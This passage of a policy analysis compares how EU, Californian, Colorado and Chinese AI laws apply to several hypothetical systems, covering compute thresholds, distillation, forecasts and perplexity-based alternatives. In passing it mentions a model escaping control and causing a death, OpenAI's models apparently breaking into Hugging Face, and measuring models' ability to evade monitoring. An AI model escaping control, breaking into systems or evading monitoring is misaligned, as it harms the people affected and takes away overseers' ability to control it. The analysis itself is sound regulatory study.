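The distilled model is clearly a general-purpose model in the EU, since it generates language and used ten times the 10^23 threshold. Whether it also has systemic risk is much harder to say. The European Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent, but it counts the compute the parent spent writing private training text. If the parent uses a trillion parameters for each token, 4.5 trillion tokens of such text would be enough to reach the threshold:

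10^24 + 2 × 10^12 × (4.5 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP

The small model could arguably be part of its parent model and share its classification. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does after its main training run as part of one model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delimit. But they also discuss a parent model and a model distilled from it as ones that may or may not be the same model, so the Commission seems to expect at least some distilled models to be separate models.

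The laboratory's choice of starting weights could matter more than either argument. Engineers sometimes start training from a trimmed version of the parent's weights instead of random numbers. The Commission would then count the parent's training, because the small model incorporates existing weights. In California, SB 1047's definition of a derivative refers to a "copy of a covered model", which might include a trimmed one. SB 53 adds the original training run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". None of these three clauses applies to a model trained only on the parent's outputs, even if it has the same abilities.

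SB 1047 came close to addressing distillation in another way. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to consider in their safety protocols whether their models could help create "another covered model" in a dangerous way. The clause would not have applied to a distilled model below the compute threshold, because such a model isn't a covered model.

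### The travel company

The travel company's position is clear under the EU rules and SB 1047 because both set an amount of fine-tuning compute that makes a company responsible for a new model. The EU threshold is a third of the original model's compute, or 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 6,700 times what the travel company used. SB 1047's threshold is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,000 times what the company used. In Europe, the company would mainly have to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

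Biden's order and SB 53 set no such amount, and it is unclear whether either applies here. The order's duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a reportable model. The finished chatbot's total training exceeds 10^26 operations, but the order didn't specify whether adding 0.005% to someone else's training counts as developing the model.

SB 53 raises the same question here as it did for Airbnb, and Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws can support either answer. It describes the compute count for a frontier model as cumulative, but it describes a frontier developer as someone who intends to use that much computing power, and the travel company never intended to. Because the company has $10 billion in revenue, it would either have no duties under SB 53 or fall straight into the top tier.

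Colorado's statute is easier to apply to the chatbot because travel is not among its covered domains and it separately excludes "customer service triage". The answer could change if the company also rented out homes long-term in Denver and had the chatbot choose the tenants.

China's rules cover the chatbot if the public can use it. Fine-tuning affects only the paperwork, and a fine-tuned copy falls somewhere between the full filing and the lighter local registration.

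### The agent inside the laboratory

All three American frontier measures cover the unreleased agent, but their requirements differ. Biden's order required a report on the training. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training and again before the laboratory used the agent for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". Running experiments for the next model appears to count as such a use, because the exception concerns the agent's own training. The laboratory would have had to assess the risk of critical harm first, and it could not have used the agent at all if the risk was unreasonable.

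SB 53 is less strict. A large developer must explain how it reviews its precautions before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state can read the developer's regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law gives it no power to stop that use.

The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act says that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", but it is harder to tell whether the Act applies to this one because the laboratory hasn't supplied it to anybody. On the Commission's reading, the Act would arguably apply if the agent maintained the laboratory's public chatbot, but probably not if it only ran experiments. If the staff give it both kinds of work, whether the Act applies could depend on which it is doing at the time.

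The Act also covers an AI *system* that a company builds for its own use, but writing code is not on the high-risk list.

China's rules on generative AI exclude the agent because the public can't use it.

### The hiring tool

A compute threshold will never reach the hiring tool. Suppose the employer fits it to 50,000 past applications with 20 pieces of information each, going through the data 100 times at about four operations per item:

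4 × 50,000 × 20 × 100 = 4 × 10^8 operations

That is four billionths of a billionth of the threshold in SB 53.

Colorado covers the tool because the statute mentions rankings both as a type of output and as a way an output can affect a decision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads it the same way. The ranking must still be more than a minimal factor, and the employer might argue that it isn't. If the employer built the tool for its own use, it isn't a "developer" under the act and doesn't have to supply technical documents. It still has to notify applicants and explain rejections.

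In Europe the tool is probably an AI system, for the same reasons as the credit scorecard, and it would then be high-risk. The duties would begin on 2 December 2027, the date Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives for the listed uses.

Colorado's drafters avoided the dispute over whether regression is AI, but their exclusion for spreadsheets that don't use machine learning could revive it. If the employer runs its regression in a spreadsheet and a recruiter studies the results, the employer could argue that regression is ordinary statistics rather than machine learning. The state would have to argue, as a European regulator would, that a program that learns weights from past decisions uses machine learning.

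China's 2022 rules list ranking among the regulated techniques, so coverage depends on whether the tool provides an internet information service. A job site that ranks candidates for thousands of employers probably does, while software on one employer's own computers probably doesn't. China's general privacy law has separate rules on automated decisions, which don't depend on whether the tool provides such a service.

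### The protein model

The protein model used five times the compute threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, so its developer would have had to report it. SB 53 doesn't cover the model, because it used only a two-hundredth of the required compute. The law also requires training on a "broad data set", and it is hard to describe a collection of protein sequences that way.

In the EU, the model passes the 10^23 test but generates no language, images or video, so the Commission's indicative criterion suggests it is excluded. The guidelines still allow that such a model may "exceptionally" be general. A regulator could use the argument made for ESM3, but it is probably weaker for a model with half the training compute.

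It is unclear whether the Chinese definition of deep synthesis covers a system that generates protein sequences. The definition ends with "other information", which officials could read broadly enough to include a string of letters generated by an algorithm. But the rules focus on public opinion and misleading content, which suggests that the drafters did not have proteins in mind.

### Patterns across the laws

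Every system has at least one "covered" in its row, but two of the columns have no practical effect because President Trump revoked the order and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Without them, no law in the table clearly covers the protein model, and only SB 53 clearly covers the internal agent. As of December 2026, Colorado's duties for the hiring tool are due to start in January, Europe's start about a year later, and China's may not apply. New York City's rule on hiring tools, which isn't in the table, could already apply if the ranking outweighs the employer's other criteria.

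The EU and China both cover the two public models, for different reasons. If the laboratory withdrew them and kept them for its staff, the Chinese rules would stop applying, and it would be uncertain whether the EU's still did. If it instead offered the public a much weaker language model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the EU's general-purpose rules would probably not apply, but the Chinese ones still would. No system in the table falls under both Colorado's act and a frontier law, although one company could easily have products covered by each.

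CSIS concluded that the EU regime covers more models than any current US state law, and the first two rows support that. The agent is an exception, because California's law explicitly covers internal use, while the EU's rules mostly depend on whether a system is placed on the market.

Seven of the 36 answers are unclear, including three in the European column and two in the Chinese one. SB 1047 has none because it used numbers for nearly everything, including fine-tuning. The protein model shows that its clear answers weren't necessarily good ones.

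All seven arise from words such as "developing" or "infers", and none from a compute total that is too close to a threshold. The invented systems make the arithmetic look easier than it is because their compute is known exactly. A real travel company might not be able to find out how much compute was used to train the model it downloaded.

### Gaps left on purpose and gaps in the wording

Drafts and stated reasons are the best evidence of whether legislators meant to leave a system out. China's regulators excluded the internal agent deliberately, since they added the exclusion between the April draft and the final rules. California also seems to have excluded the first two models deliberately. An earlier version of SB 53 covered all of a large developer's foundation models, and legislators acknowledged in the final text that models behind the frontier may one day need another law. The frontier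 laws also leave out the hiring tool on purpose, since it can't cause the kind of catastrophe they address.

The travel company's position under SB 53 looks like an accident. Nothing suggests that legislators wanted a booking service to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, but they didn't clearly exempt it. EU law is also unclear about the internal agent because of its wording. The phrase "placing on the market" comes from product safety law, where a product that nobody has sold is usually harmless to outsiders.

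It is unclear whether the Act covers the regression tool, because EU legislators deliberately excluded simple traditional software and also put hiring on the high-risk list. The Act has no rule for which of these choices takes precedence.

The protein model may have fallen outside SB 1047 through an oversight. An oversight is less plausible for SB 53, because Newsom had already drawn attention to small, specialised models in his message vetoing SB 1047.

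The two kinds of gap would need different fixes. California could settle the travel company's position with one sentence about whose compute counts. Covering the protein model would require a new category, and legislators would first have to agree on which biological models are dangerous enough to include.

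## How the definitions age and who can change them

Even without amendments, these laws would cover a different set of models each year. Developers keep using more computation for their largest models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. They also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so strong models can stay below the threshold.

### More models above a fixed threshold

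Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the first effect in four steps:

1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. On past trends the total grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Spread the other models out below the largest one. Since 2010 a few models have usually come close to it, while many more have used a small fraction of its compute.
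3. Project how many notable models developers will release. In the median scenario the number grows by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030.
4. Draw that many models at random from the spread and count those above the threshold.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

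If the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it becomes ten times larger in about 18 months, so a threshold that only one model can reach today will soon be far below the compute used for the leading models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, another 2025 forecast, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028.

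So far the count is much lower. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, while even its conservative scenario projected about ten by the start of 2027. Some of the gap may be due to missing information, since Epoch AI can count only public models whose compute it can estimate. It also counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a run, are one model in its figures but might be two under a statute. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation cited the projection of over 200 models as a sign that the American threshold will cover far more models than its drafters intended. That could still happen by 2030, but the early count gives it little support.

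Covering 200 models would be a mistake if the law is meant for the few leading companies, but not if it is meant for models that could help cause a catastrophe. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than the first models to cross that threshold, because methods will have had five more years to improve.

### Strong models below it

In early 2025, Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be "much bigger" (Willison, 2025). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, so most of them apparently stayed below California's threshold.

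If McCandlish counted compute the way SB 53 does, the law required no public report for most of Anthropic's releases in the first year it applied. In that case, if one of those models had escaped control and caused a death, the incident would also have fallen outside SB 53's loss-of-control category, which covers only frontier models. McCandlish's statement makes it easier to see why Anthropic's proposal for a federal law and AB 1, the bill to rewrite SB 53, both use a threshold of 10^25 operations.

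Better methods can also put a model outside a law's coverage without making it less capable. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 is covered in California. A competitor could build an equally capable model in 2028 with 4 × 10^25 operations and have no duties for it under California's law.

### How technical changes strain the wording

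Changing the number would deal with some of this, at least for a while. Other changes in how engineers build AI raise the question of what the law should count.

Distillation is the best-known case. The EU leaves the parent model's training out of the compute total, California's SB 53 doesn't mention the technique, and New York dropped its clause on it. The Center for Data Innovation groups distillation with three other ways of getting a cheaper model from a strong one: quantization (storing each parameter with fewer digits), pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) and sparse upcycling (splitting a trained model into parts that aren't all used at once). But those three start from the original model's parameters, so the EU would count the original training, and SB 53's reference to "a preceding foundation model" probably leads to the same result. Of the four, only distillation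 lets a developer transfer a model's ability without carrying over the operations used to train it.

Synthetic data moves computation from training to the step before it. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes text to train one with 30 billion:

writing one token: 2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^11 operations

learning from it: 6 × (3 × 10^10) = 1.8 × 10^11 operations

Generating the text takes over four times as much computation as training the small model on it. The European Commission counts both if the text is private. SB 53 counts "the original training run" and later modifications, and a developer could reasonably say that generating the data comes before both and so isn't counted. On that reading, a small model trained only on private text of this kind, in a single pass, would have a total more than five times as high in Europe as in California.

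SB 53 does count reinforcement learning, but this has two parts. The model first writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer then adjusts its parameters using the better ones. Take a model with a trillion active parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Writing attempts | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^25 |
| Learning from the best attempts | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 |

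Counting all three stages gives a total of 1.16 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. Without the attempts, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The more natural reading includes the attempts, because the method can't work without them. But California has published nothing comparable to the Commission's counting rules, and a developer this close to the threshold would have a reason to argue for excluding the attempts.

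None of the compute thresholds includes computation spent on answering. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations per token, so an agent that writes 10 million tokens while working on a hard problem uses 10^18, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. The agent might not succeed without that extra work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The customer often decides how long a model works on a problem, so a model's abilities can grow after the developer has finished training it and settled its legal status. If the developer then trains a new model on those answers, the computation used to produce them counts toward the EU's threshold.

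New architectures cause more problems for a law's compute threshold than for its wording. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lists several designs that need fewer operations than the standard one. Google DeepMind's Griffin, for example, performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. At equal size, that would let a developer match a 10^26 model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, although some of the difference may come from better data. A law that counts operations still applies to Griffin without amendment, whereas one that lists techniques might not, but models like Griffin would cross the threshold later than the law's drafters would have wanted.

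Agents built from several models are harder to classify. Suppose one model plans (trained with 6 × 10^25 operations), another writes code (5 × 10^25) and a third checks the work (4 × 10^25). Training them took 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total, but none of them is a frontier model in California by itself. The state could argue that the three together are one model, because SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "system". But the law counts "the original training run", in the singular, and if three companies trained the three models, it is hard to say who the developer of the whole would be. In the EU, each of the three is above the systemic-risk threshold by itself, so the problem arises only with smaller models.

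### The argument over compute thresholds

Researchers were already arguing about compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler defended using one as a first filter, followed by tests. The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized the policy as governments had written it. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

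Recent evidence favors Hooker's side. McCandlish's statement makes it harder to treat 10^26 as the edge of the frontier. So do figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but later training led o1 to score 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. This counts against a threshold that includes later training, as SB 53's does, only if that training used little compute, and the figures don't include how much it used.

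Heim and Koessler's position holds up better than the laws that adopted compute thresholds. They use compute only to pick out models worth testing, so it doesn't have to match danger closely, and no critic has found a substitute that a developer can calculate so early. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, criticise compute thresholds throughout their article but accept that companies need a clear test, and they don't propose another. They also warn that developers might stop training just below the threshold and sell a more error-prone model. That seems unlikely under SB 53, whose duties are largely to write and publish documents, and more likely under a law that requires costly audits.

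A first filter most needs a second way to cover the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold. California has no equivalent, so every efficient model that stays under its threshold is outside the category.

### Other ways to draw the line

The table below compares the alternatives using SB 53's criteria for the state's yearly review, which are early notice, simplicity and outside verification (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The last column adds a criterion that the section doesn't list.

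| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly | Partly, from chip use | Loosely |
| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Best of the five, for the dangers tested |
| Share of the largest run | Only if rivals' totals are known | Yes, once someone publishes the line | Only if rivals disclose | Loosely, and old models drop out |
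| Company spending | Usually | Fairly | Yes, through audited accounts | Weakly |
| Perplexity | As a forecast | No | Not at present | Misses gains from later training |

California chose the criteria on which capability tests do worst and omitted the one on which they do best. Outside checking may become easier, because Governor Newsom says he has ordered state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, one on independent organisations that assess models for safety and one on a state register of AI auditors. Neither law changes who is covered, but they could supply people qualified to run capability tests if a later law used those tests.

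A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 235 above 10^26 by then. But suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 and the law covers anything above a tenth of it. A model trained with 10^26 is covered. If a rival then finishes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered, though its abilities haven't changed. Its developer might not know, because companies often keep their compute totals secret. An agency could solve that problem by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one threshold each January, but a model could still lose coverage because a rival trained a larger one.

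Spending is easier to know in advance. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six tests of a company's size, including $500 million a year in AI research and development, more than 500 AI employees, and $1 billion in capital raised for AI. The start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales, which SB 53 puts in its lighter tier, would meet the capital test before it rented any chips. The proposal also has a separate capability requirement, which is sensible because a company's budget is weak evidence about any particular model. Spending tests suit duties that fall on a whole company, such as protecting whistleblowers, but they are a poor way to choose which models need testing.

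### Perplexity

The newest candidate comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text and use the result in shared safety standards. The proposal was for limits that companies would adopt themselves, but a legislature could use the same measure in a definition.

After the main training run, the developer shows the model text that it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

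loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, and they began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

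Perplexity reflects some of the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. If a new architecture learns more from each operation, perplexity falls even though total compute doesn't rise. Developers can also forecast perplexity, which helps with California's first criterion.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve and then described three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets them out. The first is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as these figures for OpenAI's models show:

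| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that applied to every model with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable of the two. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it organises training or formats the test. For example, it could save some of its best data for a stage after the measurement. The third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". This third objection is weaker against a definition that only triggers reports, because a company has less reason to redesign its training to avoid reporting.

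Kaplan also raises another problem for a legal definition. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. If one company's code is repetitive and another's is unusual, the same model could have a loss of 0.78 on the first and 0.85 on the second. A regulator would need a common test text, kept secret so that nobody trained on it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly a perplexity threshold would go out of date. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A perplexity threshold would therefore still go out of date, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold, which also misses gains in the main training run. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to closed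 models, especially if a cap made later training the main way to improve them.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what worries people about the models. But they would fail California's tests of simplicity and early notice if a law used them to define its scope, and they fit better into the duties of companies the law already covers.

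### Who can change the number

Since every measure goes out of date, it matters who can replace it and how quickly.

| Law | Who acts | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| SB 53 | The legislature, advised yearly by the Department of Technology | A new statute |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, approved by a new board |

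The EU has the most usable power of the three. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which is a rule it writes under authority given by a statute. The rule takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but the Commission hasn't changed it yet.

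*SB 1047* would have come close to this. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the agency's regulations. The first regulations were due by 1 January 2027. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the original definition stays in force until the agency adopts a new one, so a missed deadline would have left the old threshold in place.

Legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 in September 2025, replacing the Attorney General's role with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, the same date SB 1047's first regulations would have been due, and California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* calls for another every January after that. Any change would still require legislators to pass a bill.

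There are good reasons to keep the decision with elected legislators. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 could multiply the number of covered models by six, going by the May 2026 count, which is a large step for an agency to take alone. But a bill introduced in December might not take effect for a year or more, and the largest training runs could be several times bigger by then.

The department's instructions could also support either raising or lowering the threshold. It must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the frontier means the largest training runs, the threshold should rise as they grow. If it means the most capable models, McCandlish's statement is a reason to lower it. The department also has to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. One candidate is in a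 Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 and covers American investment in Chinese AI. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, the rule prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. But the rule is meant to keep money and expertise from a rival, so the department could reasonably decide that it is no guide to catastrophic risk.

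The California Department of Technology accepted public comments for the first review only until 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and six months before the figures from McCandlish and Kaplan. The department can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. Legislators introduced AB 1 more than three weeks before the department's report was due.

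The department's role is broader than the Commission's in one respect. The Commission can use its delegated power to change the threshold for systemic risk, but it can't rewrite the definition of a general-purpose model. California's department can recommend new wording for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so it could propose wording that settles whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. Its yearly review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that most likely failed in July.
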